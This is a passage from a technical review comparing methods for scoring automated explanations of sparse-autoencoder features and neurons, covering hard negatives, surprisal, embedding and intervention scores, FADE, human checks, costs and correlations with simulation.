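The scale combines some of what detection and fuzzing test separately. An explanation that gets the subject right but the token wrong can score 1 or 2 on the scale, but would score 0 on fuzzing and 1 on detection. Grading each passage also shows where an explanation stops fitting. Templeton and colleagues rated roughly 1,000 activations for each feature and plotted the grades against activation strength. For the features they tested this way, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude judged the text that produced strong activations to be highly consistent with the explanations. The researchers also checked some of the ratings by hand. But they had chosen these features for their straightforward interpretations, so the results are weak evidence about a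 typical feature.

The larger problem is that Claude rated only activating text, so the method can detect an explanation that is too narrow but not one that is too broad. If a feature fires on "don't stop" and "won't stop" but not on "bus stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" would still earn a 3 on every example, because Claude would never be shown "bus stop". Templeton and colleagues present the ratings as a measure of specificity, which in their usage corresponds to the explanation's recall, so a high rating does not mean that the explanation is precise.

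*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to deal with vague explanations through its prompt. A model sees an explanation and several activating passages, with the strongest span in each marked as the main evidence. The prompt says that similar sentence topics are not enough, and tells the model to be conservative about vague wording such as "things" or "important words" and to reject features whose marked spans have unrelated meanings. This should catch some bad explanations with little compute. It won't catch a clear but wrong explanation, such as "the word 'stop'" for a feature that doesn't activate on most uses of the word, because that error only shows up in text where the feature is inactive.

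### Hard negatives

Detection and fuzzing do include such text, but random passages rarely contain the cases that distinguish an overly broad explanation from the correct one. If one in 200 random passages uses "stop" in some other way, as in the earlier example, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has an average detection score of 0.9975, practically the same as the correct explanation's score.

**Hard negatives** are non-activating passages that resemble activating ones. For the "stop" feature, these might be passages about bus stops or full stops. The scorer accepts all of them if it applies the broad explanation faithfully. In fuzzing, however, the result also depends on which token the code marks. The table assumes 32-token passages with one mark each.

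| Non-activating passages | Detection score for "the word 'stop'" | Fuzzing score for "the word 'stop'" |
|---|---|---|
| Random text, random token marked | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Other uses of "stop", random token marked | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Other uses of "stop", with "stop" marked | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the random mark lands on "stop" only once in 32 passages, so the scorer correctly rejects nearly all the others. Hard negatives therefore add little to fuzzing unless the marks fall on the confusing word.

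If a fraction h of the negatives are hard, the broad explanation's detection score is 1 − h/2. When half are hard, it scores 0.75, which is about the median for real explanations on ordinary tests. A clear failure on hard negatives can therefore be difficult to spot in a single combined score.

Hard negatives are difficult to find for millions of features without a person choosing them. Paulo and colleagues propose using passages that activate features with similar directions in the SAE's decoder. Large SAEs often split one broad feature into several narrower ones, so there might be one feature for "don't stop" and a close neighbour for "bus stop". Passages that activate the "bus stop" feature would then be good counterexamples for the "don't stop" feature.

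EleutherAI tried drawing negative examples from similar features in 2024, but left the results in an appendix because its method did not properly account for features that fire together. A passage such as "don't stop at the bus stop" could activate both the feature being explained and a similar one, and counting it as a negative would penalise a correct explanation. The pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also draws some of its negatives this way.

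According to the documentation for delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released, users can instead choose non-activating passages that are close in meaning to the activating ones. The code converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and searches for near matches. With this option, the explainer is also given some of the non-activating passages, which should make it less likely to write a broad explanation. The search may still miss the "stop" problem, since the passages closest in meaning to "don't stop" might contain "keep going" rather than "bus stop".

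*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses the feature's activations to choose hard passages, which avoids having to judge which texts are similar. For each feature, the test has 20 activating passages, 10 with zero activation and 10 near misses, in which the activation rises but stays below the threshold for counting as active. But some near misses may contain a weaker form of what the explanation describes. A yes-or-no explanation can't express that difference, so a low score could reflect the choice of threshold rather than a mistake in the explanation.

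In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a model reads an explanation and ten passages, five from the feature's strongest activations and five negatives from other features, and has to pick the feature's own five. It was correct 85.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a second test, the model reads a feature's activating text and has to choose its explanation from ten candidates, nine of them for other features. It was right 79.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Both results show that the explanations carry information about their features. They would be stronger evidence of precision if the other features were similar to the one being tested, because telling a bridge feature from a cooking feature doesn't require a precise explanation.

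Neither random nor hard negatives show how precise an explanation would be on ordinary text. If the "stop" feature fires on one passage in 1,000, and the word appears in another five where the feature doesn't fire, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has a precision of 17%. Reporting accuracy on random and hard negatives separately, along with how often the feature fires, would be more useful than combining everything into one balanced accuracy.

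## How do surprisal, embedding and intervention scores work?

Surprisal and embedding scoring use the explanation to calculate a number for each passage, whereas detection, fuzzing and rubric ratings rely on a model's written verdict. The score is the AUROC of those numbers. Intervention scoring instead evaluates explanations that describe what the feature does to the model's output. Other methods generate new text from the explanation and check whether the feature fires on it.

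### Surprisal scoring

A good explanation should make activating text easier to predict. To test this, Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70b, which continues text and is not trained to follow instructions. The prompt contains a few sample explanations, each followed by sentences that fit it, and then the explanation being tested. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to each test passage as the next sentence in the list.

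Some passages are easy to predict whatever the explanation says. To correct for this, Paulo and colleagues also measure the passage's probability under a fixed default explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". For a passage x, an explanation z and the default explanation z₀:

information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

Here is an example with invented numbers (natural logarithms) for the explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'".

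| Passage | Log-probability with the explanation | Log-probability with the default | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please don't stop talking yet" (activating) | −18.0 | −21.5 | 3.5 |
| "it won't stop raining today" (activating) | −17.2 | −19.0 | 1.8 |
| "the bus stop was empty" (non-activating) | −20.1 | −22.2 | 2.1 |
| "thank you very much indeed" (non-activating) | −9.0 | −8.2 | −0.8 |

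The explanation makes the first passage about 33 times as probable, since e^3.5 ≈ 33. The activating passage has the higher information value in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Without the default explanation, the AUROC would be 0.5, because "thank you very much indeed" is the most predictable passage under either explanation.

Paulo and colleagues intended surprisal to reward explanations for getting both the context and the token right. But log p(x | z) is a sum over every token in the passage, so a small gain on many tokens can outweigh a large gain on one. An explanation about banking that makes 20 of a passage's 32 tokens 10% more probable raises the information value by 1.9, while an explanation that makes a single token five times as probable raises it by 1.6. As in detection, the scorer also isn't told which token the feature fired on, so an explanation that names the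 wrong token can still score well.

### Embedding scoring

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processes the explanation and each passage separately. In Paulo and colleagues' version, an instruction to retrieve related sentences comes before the explanation. The number for each passage is its cosine similarity to the query:

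cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's list of numbers and d is the passage's. Their similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A good explanation should rank activating passages above non-activating ones, as a good search query ranks relevant documents first.

Paulo and colleagues used Stella-400M, an encoder with 400 million parameters. The median score was about 0.68 for real explanations and 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. An encoder with 7 billion parameters did little better, although Paulo and colleagues say the method needs more study. A likely reason is that any encoder summarises the whole passage in one list of numbers, and a single token has little influence on that summary.

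Two features in Gemma 2 9b show how much simulation and embedding scores can differ. One fires on the word "plus", in sentences about construction costs, potato bread and comic books. Its explanation, which mentions logical operators, conjunctions and "simple addition", scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding, because the sentences have no topic in common and none of them is about conjunctions. The other feature's explanation refers to words that "indicate direction, movement, or progression". It scored 0.74 on embedding because most of the activating passages mention motion, but only 0.04 on simulation because the simulator picked the wrong words within them.

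Explanations about grammar are probably at a particular disadvantage. The phrase "third-person pronouns" is more similar to a linguistics textbook than to a sentence containing "she". Using random non-activating passages worsens the bias toward topic, since topic alone is usually enough to rule them out.

This preference may also affect which explainer scores best. The median embedding score was slightly higher for explanations written from the strongest examples (0.70) than for those written from all ten deciles (0.68), whereas fuzzing and detection scores were both higher for the latter. The difference is small, but a researcher who tuned a pipeline on embedding scores alone could choose the wrong examples.

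Across 800 explanations, surprisal and embedding scores correlated more strongly with each other (Spearman correlation of 0.79) than either did with simulation, fuzzing or detection scores. Using both therefore provides less independent evidence than using one of them with fuzzing.

### Intervention scoring

Some features have an obvious effect on the output but no obvious pattern in the input. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires wherever such words are likely to come next. Those places are hard to describe in terms of the preceding text, and the feature's ordinary explanation scored only 0.6 on detection.

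For these features, they write the explanation from the effect. They strengthen the feature at the end of ten prompts and show the explainer which next tokens became more probable. To score the explanation, they take 30 other prompts, each cut off at the first token on which the feature fires. The model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8b, then reads each passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the code measures how probable the explanation is as the ending. The score is:

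S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

E means an average, x is a prompt, i is text written with the intervention, g is text written without it, and z is the explanation. If the explanation "reputation" has an average log-probability of −6 after i and −9 after g, the score is 3. Intervention scoring measures how well the text predicts the explanation, which is the reverse of what surprisal scoring measures.

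A strong enough intervention would make almost any feature look easy to explain, because the model would write the same word over and over. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same intervention strength, which Paulo and colleagues define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal and altered next-token probabilities:

D_KL = Σ p_normal × log(p_normal / p_altered)

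If two tokens normally have a 50% chance each and the intervention changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.22. For each feature, the code searches for the amount of strengthening that brings the divergence within about 10% of a chosen value.

SAE features scored higher than features from an untrained SAE, and higher than the same features with shuffled explanations. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output.

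In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues conclude that some features that are hard to explain from their inputs are easier to explain from their effects. The reputation feature supports this, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The correlation was close to zero in the early layers, where all the intervention scores were low, and in layer 41, for no clear reason. Fuzzing was also used to score explanations written from activating text, while intervention scoring was used on explanations written from effects, so the result does not show that the two methods would disagree about the same explanation.

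### Explanations written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare explanations written from activating text with two kinds written from the feature's effect on the output:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for every possible next token. The explainer reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This method doesn't need any activating text.
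- **TokenChange** runs 32 short random prompts with and without a high activation for the feature. The explainer reads the tokens whose scores changed most.

It can help to know both what activates a feature and how the feature changes the model's output. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would reveal alone.

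To test explanations against the model's output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate three sets of text, one by altering the explained feature and the other two by altering a different random feature for each. GPT-4o mini reads the explanation and chooses the matching set, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers fix the KL divergence at 0.25 and 0.5 because the text began to degrade at higher values.

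For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2b, the model chose correctly 49% of the time using explanations written from activating text, 57% using VocabProj and 55% using TokenChange. VocabProj and TokenChange had no such advantage for a similar group in GPT-2 small, where the figures were 44%, 43% and 43%. Explanations written from activating text were usually better at predicting what makes the feature fire, and combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best.

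The researchers also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 features where both had passed their tests. Only 41% were similar. In 23% the explanations complemented each other, in another 23% the VocabProj explanation was more general, and in 13% they had no clear relation. An output-based explanation could therefore score low on detection simply because detection is the wrong test for it.

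VocabProj can also explain features with no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and built prompts from their output-based explanations and the associated tokens. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the features in the model's main internal state and 9% of those in its MLP layers, where the neurons are. But 73% of the features they activated fired on a prompt with just a start-of-text marker and one token, while only 12% fired on a sentence written from the explanation. Most of these cases therefore show that the feature can fire but don't show that its explanation is correct.

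### Scoring by generated text

If an explanation is right, new text written to fit it should activate the feature. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to vision models. It uses an image generator to make pictures from the explanation, then compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control images. One score is the AUROC, and the other is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the control images. *LINE* (2026) still uses this test for vision neurons.

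Kopf and colleagues checked their method on an image classifier's output neurons, whose correct explanations are known because each neuron stands for a labelled class such as "coffee mug". The correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels 0.44 to 0.49. This is good evidence that the score can separate correct explanations from completely wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the score can separate a good explanation from a slightly better one. Image generators are also poor at depicting abstract explanations such as "white areas", so these may score badly even when they are accurate.

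The same approach works with text. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The explanation passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. This test is easy to pass. Suppose a feature responds only to "don't stop" and "won't stop", but its explanation is "the word 'stop'". If each sentence written from that explanation has a one in five chance of containing either phrase, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five activates the feature. The explanation then passes, provided the unrelated sentences don't activate the feature. *SAGE* (2025) uses a stricter measure called "generative accuracy", the share of generated sentences that push the feature above half of its highest activation in the ten strongest examples.

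Neither version penalises an explanation for being too narrow, so "'stop' after 'don't'" would get a perfect score.

This matters more when the score becomes a training target. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train an explainer to prefer explanations that lead to text with the highest single activation. One explanation of a feature in Gemma 2 9b lists the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular file, the "Zone" class and the concepts "async" and "Future". Text written from it reached an activation of 135.5, well above the feature's listed maximum of 80.6. Text written from the competing explanation, which described code and web development in general, had an activation of 0. The longer explanation is clearly more informative, but the reward depends on finding one very strong trigger, not on covering the feature's weaker or more varied uses.

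### FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures so that different mistakes show up separately.

For **clarity**, a model writes passages based on the explanation, and the code compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. The score is |2 × AUROC − 1|, so an AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.5 (chance) becomes 0.

**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural text. It uses about 500 passages, some that activate the feature strongly and others from lower in its activation range. A model rates each passage as not expressing the explanation, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it. The code discards the partial matches and tests whether activations are higher on the clear matches than on the non-matches.

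**Purity** tests whether the feature's strongest activations are all on text that fits the explanation. It uses the same rated passages and calculates average precision:

AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j

At each activation threshold j, the precision p_j is the share of passages above the threshold that fit the explanation, and the recall r_j is the share of all fitting passages that are above it. If the passages with the highest and third-highest activations out of four fit, purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83. Here the feature is the classifier and the explanation determines the correct labels, so precision and recall are swapped relative to detection. Low purity mainly means that the explanation misses some of what activates the feature.

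**Faithfulness** tests the output. The model continues 50 passages with the feature's activation multiplied by factors from −50 to 50, and another model judges whether each continuation expresses the explanation:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R_max is the highest share of matching continuations at any factor, and R₀ is the share with the feature switched off. If R_max is 20% and R₀ is 2%, the score is 0.18. Unlike Paulo and colleagues, Puri and colleagues don't fix the KL divergence or check that the altered text still makes sense, so a high score may partly reflect a very strong intervention.

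A feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" shows why it helps to separate the measures. Its explanation, just "belt", scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because most new sentences about belts didn't activate the feature. Responsiveness was probably high because few of the weakly activating passages mentioned belts.

A neuron in Llama 3.1 8b showed the opposite pattern. Its explanation covered names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" and had a simulation score of 0.77, but its purity was close to zero because the neuron also responded to "is" and to some computer code. Across the model's neurons, the tenth of explanations with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) handles features that respond to more than one thing by writing several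 explanations for each feature and testing each explanation against control text.

FADE also supports the case for output-based explanations. On SAE features in Gemma 2 2b, explanations written from the tokens a feature promotes had the highest average faithfulness, 0.29 compared with 0.21 for those written from activating text. Their clarity was much lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.57.

### Which of these have researchers compared with people?

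Paulo and colleagues compared surprisal and embedding scores with human ratings and found Spearman correlations of 0.34 and 0.32, about half the correlation for fuzzing. They did not compare intervention scores with human ratings.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two human checks. In the first, three graduate students did the same matching task as GPT-4o mini for 100 features, and the model did well enough by a standard statistical test to justify using it as the judge. In the second, six students rated how well explanations of another 100 features described the inputs and the outputs. Their ratings ranked the methods in largely the same order as the automatic tests, although VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than expected. This agreement supports using the tests to compare explainers, but it is much weaker support for trusting a pass or fail on one feature.

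Puri and colleagues checked FADE's rating model, GPT-4o mini, against GPT-4o rather than against people. The two models gave the same rating 88.6% of the time, but always answering "not expressed" would have matched GPT-4o about 85% of the time, because GPT-4o gave that rating to most passages. On passages that GPT-4o rated as clearly fitting, agreement was 79%.

Kopf and colleagues relied on known class labels and left human assessment to future work. For text, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes a blinded check of a closely related method that generates text from a feature's activating examples instead of its explanation. Annotators rated how closely 102 passages resembled those examples. About 60% were generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, and the rest were real activating passages or text generated for unrelated features. The check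 is useful because a passage that fails to activate the feature counts against it only if the passage fits the pattern. Scores based on text generated from explanations need the same check, because a model that writes poor examples could make a correct explanation look wrong.

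## How much cheaper are the alternatives?

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, using prices for the open model Llama 70b and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Repeated" tokens are the instructions and worked examples that stay the same across prompts.

| Method | Input tokens per feature (repeated) | Output tokens per feature | Cost on Llama 70b | Cost on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
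|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 (14,200) | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 (11,900) | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 (87,500) | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 (451,000) | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The dollar figures imply prices of about $0.34 per million input tokens and $0.39 per million output tokens for Llama, and $3 and $15 for Claude. Detection on Llama, for example, needs 17,000 × 100,000 = 1.7 billion input tokens, which cost $578. The 24 million output tokens add $9, for a total of $587, compared with $588 in the table.

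On the same model, all-at-once simulation therefore costs five to six times as much as the two cheap tests. Token-by-token simulation costs about 30 times as much on Llama and 35 to 40 times as much on Claude.

Embedding scoring is cheaper still, at roughly $50 for all 100,000 features (about 4,000 tokens per feature at $0.13 per million tokens). Researchers can also rewrite an explanation without embedding the passages again, so the method suits quick iteration on explanations before a better test, which is the use Paulo and colleagues suggest.

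### Where the difference comes from

At five passages per prompt, detection and fuzzing each take 20 requests to score 100 passages. All-at-once simulation takes 100 requests, one per passage. The prompts are similar in length, at about 850 tokens for detection, 980 for fuzzing and 1,050 for simulation, so nearly all of the difference in input tokens comes from the number of requests. In simulation, 83% of the input is the same text repeated in every request. If a simulator could handle five passages per prompt, it would need about 35,000 input tokens per feature, twice as many as detection. Its predictions might get worse, but this seems worth testing.

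The counts in the token-by-token row fit one prompt of about 5,000 tokens per passage, with a 467-token reply listing all the predictions, much better than one request per token. A hundred passages of 32 tokens contain 3,200 tokens, so one request per token would leave only 155 input tokens for each request, too few for instructions and worked examples. Sending one request per token, and repeating just the 875 shared tokens of the all-at-once prompt each time, would take 2.8 million input tokens per feature. That would cost around $95,000 on Llama.

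Written replies are expensive because providers charge more for output than for input. In the token-by-token row, output makes up 9% of the tokens but 32% of the cost on Claude.

All-at-once simulation needs log-probabilities for the tokens in a prompt, so researchers who can't get them have to use the more expensive version. Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of the best closed models don't return them, so the $31,500 cost of all-at-once simulation on Claude is hypothetical. The protocol in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses GPT-4 to write explanations but GPT-3.5 to simulate, because OpenAI's public service returned log-probabilities only for GPT-3.5.

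These ratios all assume the same number of passages for each method, but researchers use different numbers in practice. Paulo and colleagues' 200-passage detection test would cost about $1,180 per 100,000 features on Llama. All-at-once simulation on the traditional ten passages would cost about $360, or somewhat more with OpenAI's longer passages. The savings per passage therefore mostly go toward testing explanations more thoroughly rather than lowering the total cost.

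### Should the comparison use the same model?

Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the cost of fuzzing and detection on Llama with the cost of simulation on Claude. They had both models score the same explanations, and only the median simulation score was higher with Claude, the stronger and more expensive model. It rose from 0.29 with Llama to 0.33 with Claude, while the median detection score fell slightly from 0.74 to 0.72 and the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76.

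On this basis, detection is about 54 times cheaper than all-at-once simulation and about 370 times cheaper than the token-by-token version. These ratios probably overstate the savings from detection, and the same-model ratios are a safer guide. A gain of 0.04 matters if the goal is to predict activations as well as possible, but a researcher who only wants to rank explanations may do nearly as well with Llama as the simulator.

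The total cost also depends on the number of features scored. Paulo and colleagues ran simulation with Claude on only 100 features because of the high cost. Based on their table, scoring those features on 200 passages each would cost about $440.

### EleutherAI's earlier estimates

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that scoring explanations for a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $2,540 using detection or fuzzing and $96,000 using simulation. With GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model, the estimates were $125 and $4,700.

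These estimates cover five passages per feature instead of 100. Scaling up to 100 passages and down to 100,000 features doubles them, giving about $5,100 for detection and $192,000 for simulation on Claude. The later table has $5,500 and $219,100, so the two agree fairly well. The table's simulation figure comes from its token-by-token row, which is consistent with EleutherAI's simulator writing out its predictions in a structured format called JSON.

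EleutherAI also timed the methods on a single graphics processor (GPU) with a compressed version of Llama 3 70b. Scoring five passages took 4.3 seconds with detection or fuzzing and 74 seconds with simulation. The 17-fold difference is partly due to the software that forced the simulator to produce valid JSON.

The post's best-known figures are its total costs for 1.5 million GPT-2 features: $1,300 with Llama 3.1, $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $200,000 with earlier methods. Earlier methods therefore cost about 150 times as much as Llama 3.1, but that ratio is misleading for two reasons.

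- **The totals seem to cover very little testing.** At EleutherAI's Claude prices, writing the explanations costs $5,100 and one five-passage test costs $3,800, which together come close to the $8,500. EleutherAI's actual 70-passage detection test would cost about $53,000 for 1.5 million features.
- **Part of the saving probably comes from a cheaper model.** With Claude, the saving falls to about 24 times. Even the $200,000 is hard to reproduce, since explanations plus five simulated passages come to about $149,000 at the same prices.

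### Costs at late-2026 prices

Cheap models have become much cheaper since then, but the strongest ones have not. OpenAI's low-cost model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40 for the company's most capable generally available model, nearly three times the 2024 prices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Both companies also offer prompt caching, which means they store the model's work on the start of a prompt and charge less when later requests begin with the same text. Repeated tokens then cost $0.01 per million on Luna and $0.20 per million on Fable. The table applies these prices to Paulo and colleagues' token counts, again for 100,000 features and 100 passages per feature.

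| Method | Luna | Luna with caching | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $208 | $81 | $16,700 | $5,600 |
| Detection | $182 | $75 | $14,600 | $5,300 |
| Simulation, all at once (if the provider returned log-probabilities) | $1,050 | $262 | $83,900 | $15,700 |
| Simulation, token by token | $7,300 | $3,250 | $584,000 | $233,000 |

Caching helps all-at-once simulation most, because so much of its input is repeated. It cuts the cost from between five and six times that of the cheap tests to around three times. The token-by-token version still costs at least 40 times as much as the cheap tests, because caching gives no discount on output. With caching, output accounts for 72% of that version's cost on Luna and 80% on Fable. Replying with a list of 32 numbers separated by commas would take about 64 tokens instead of 467. This would cut the cost on Luna from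 $3,250 to about $1,230, although the model might lose its place in the passage.

The table leaves out a few things that could change these costs:

- **Storing the prompt.** Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* sheet charges 1.25 or 2 times the input price to store text in the cache, depending on how long it stays there. This hardly matters when thousands of requests share the same prompt.
- **Minimum prompt lengths.** According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, caches prompts from 512 tokens up. Detection repeats only about 600 tokens per request, so a slightly higher minimum would remove its discount.
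- **Batch processing.** Anthropic halves its prices for requests sent as a batch, which suits this kind of work.
- **Reasoning.** If the scorer wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, detection would cost an extra $500 on Luna and $40,000 on Fable, far more than the test itself.

Newer models may also split text into tokens differently, so the figures are only approximate.

Simulation is now affordable for a sample of features. SAEBench scores 1,000 features per SAE, and simulating that many token by token on Luna would cost about $73 without caching. The low price doesn't show that Luna simulates accurately, but Llama 70b was already close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so a cheap model from late 2026 is probably good enough for many purposes. Researchers still use simulation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, includes it alongside detection and fuzzing.

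Cost still matters for the largest SAEs. For the roughly 12 million active features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, detection on Luna would cost about $9,000 with caching, while token-by-token simulation would cost about $390,000. On Fable, even detection would cost more than $600,000.

### Cheaper simulators

Researchers can also reduce the compute needed by changing the simulator. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the non-profit research lab Transluce, found the all-at-once method too slow because it needs a large model and a long prompt. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they instead trained a version of Llama 3.1 8b to output an activation from 0 to 10 at each token. Its prompt contains only the explanation and the passage, without worked examples or an "unknown" after every token.

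Choi and colleagues trained the simulator in two stages. They first trained it on true activations from about 2,100 neurons, paired with randomly chosen candidate explanations. They then used this simulator to choose the best explanations for 2,000 new neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

They used it to score explanations for all 458,752 neurons of the kind they studied in Llama 3.1 8b. Each neuron had 25 candidate explanations for its strongest positive activations and 25 for its strongest negative ones, and the simulator tested each candidate on 25 passages. The scoring took 2,891 GPU-hours and cost $5,174, or about $23 per 100,000 explanations. With 100 passages per candidate, it would cost about $90 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the cost of detection on Llama 70b in 2024, even though these passages were about three times as long. Writing the candidates cost three times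 as much as simulating them.

That is the best evidence that simulation doesn't have to be expensive, but the figure leaves out the cost of training and assumes that the GPUs stay busy. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that a trained simulator could learn links between explanations and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognise. For 100 neurons, their simulator gave automated explanations an average score of 0.61 and human ones 0.55. An ordinary Llama 70b simulator gave 0.38 and 0.34. It is reassuring that both simulators scored the automated explanations higher, but the trained one's much higher scores don't necessarily mean that it uses explanations better. Chen trained a far smaller scorer on passages from Neuronpedia, and a version trained without any explanations still reached 83% of the full version's score.

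A small open model can also do simulation scoring without special training. Paulo and colleagues' median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 8b and 0.29 with the 70b model. Chen ran the same small model with the all-at-once method and processed 11,590 passages in 2 hours and 10 minutes on one H200, a high-end GPU. At that speed, 100 passages for each of 100,000 features would take nearly 1,900 GPU-hours, so this set-up wouldn't save much. But the GPU used only 4.6% of its capacity on average, because the software spent most of its time sorting through log-probabilities on the CPU. Reading only the log-probabilities for the whole numbers from 0 to 10 would avoid this.

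It would also fix another problem. When Chen first requested the 20 most likely tokens at each position, 21 of 100 test passages failed because at least one position had no number among those tokens.

Typed decision models, a newer option, choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. Jev, the commercial one that Chen tested, costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Chen estimates that detection with Jev would cost $58 per 100,000 features at 100 passages each, while simulation would cost $931 with a two-level scale and $2,222 with a ten-level one. Both simulation prices are below the $3,600 for Llama 70b, but they are 16 to 38 times the price of detection because Jev's prompt repeats the scale for every token. The two-level scale was less accurate on OpenAI's neurons, and two open typed models failed at the task.

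With fewer passages, the total cost is modest. Chen estimates that simulating 425,984 features, the number in a 16,000-feature SAE on each of Gemma 2 2b's 26 layers, would cost $794 with the two-level scale and OpenAI's budget of 640 tokens per feature. With eight requests running at a time, it would take 156 hours, compared with 17 hours for detection, so time could be a tighter limit than money.

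### Human raters

Human raters cost more than the cheap tests but sometimes less than simulation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used online workers to evaluate explanations of vision neurons, budgeted $0.004 for each input a person judged. With 90 inputs and two raters per input, each explanation cost about $0.72, or $72,000 per 100,000 explanations. That is over 100 times the cost of detection on Llama 70b, but a third of the cost of token-by-token simulation on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Judging an image is probably quicker than reading a passage, so the same work on text would cost more.

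A less thorough test is cheaper. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), workers earned $0.08 per response for rating how well each description fitted most of a neuron's ten most activating images, shown together. At that rate, one response for each of 100,000 neurons would cost $8,000. But the test can't detect an explanation that is too broad, because it includes no non-activating images.

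Writing explanations by hand takes much longer. The human expert in Choi and colleagues' study spent six hours explaining 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes each, and could check drafts against the simulator. At that rate, 100,000 features would take 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work.

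## Do the cheaper scores agree with simulation?

Fuzzing agrees with simulation fairly well, detection only moderately, and embedding and surprisal weakly. The main evidence comes from Paulo and colleagues, who used all five methods to score 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9b. They computed each score from 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, sampled as in their detection test, and used Llama 3.1 70b for simulation, fuzzing and detection. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

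| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 1 | 0.79 |

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.75 means that fuzzing and simulation put two randomly chosen explanations in the same order about 78% of the time. Detection agrees with simulation about 65% of the time, embedding 59% and surprisal 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

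The pattern looks stable. The Pearson correlations are all within 0.02 of these figures, and the four alternative scores came out in the same order in a version of the comparison with 600 explanations. But simulation here used 200 passages from the whole activation range instead of the traditional ten, so the table doesn't show how well the alternative scores would match the simulation scores in older papers.

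### Tokens and contexts

Simulation and fuzzing scores depend heavily on whether the explanation identifies the right token, while embedding and surprisal scores depend mostly on whether it fits the whole passage. Detection falls between these two groups. It also scores whole passages, but it correlates about as well with fuzzing (0.73) as with embedding (0.71).

Random error alone can't explain why detection and simulation have a correlation of only 0.44. If simulation, fuzzing and detection all measured a single quality, each with its own independent errors, that correlation would be at least 0.73 × 0.75 = 0.55, the product of detection's and simulation's correlations with fuzzing. Among explanations with the same fuzzing score, those with higher detection scores tend to have slightly lower simulation scores (a partial correlation of about −0.24).

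A formula from Chen helps to explain why detection and simulation come apart. It splits a simulation score into a part from within passages and a part from between them:

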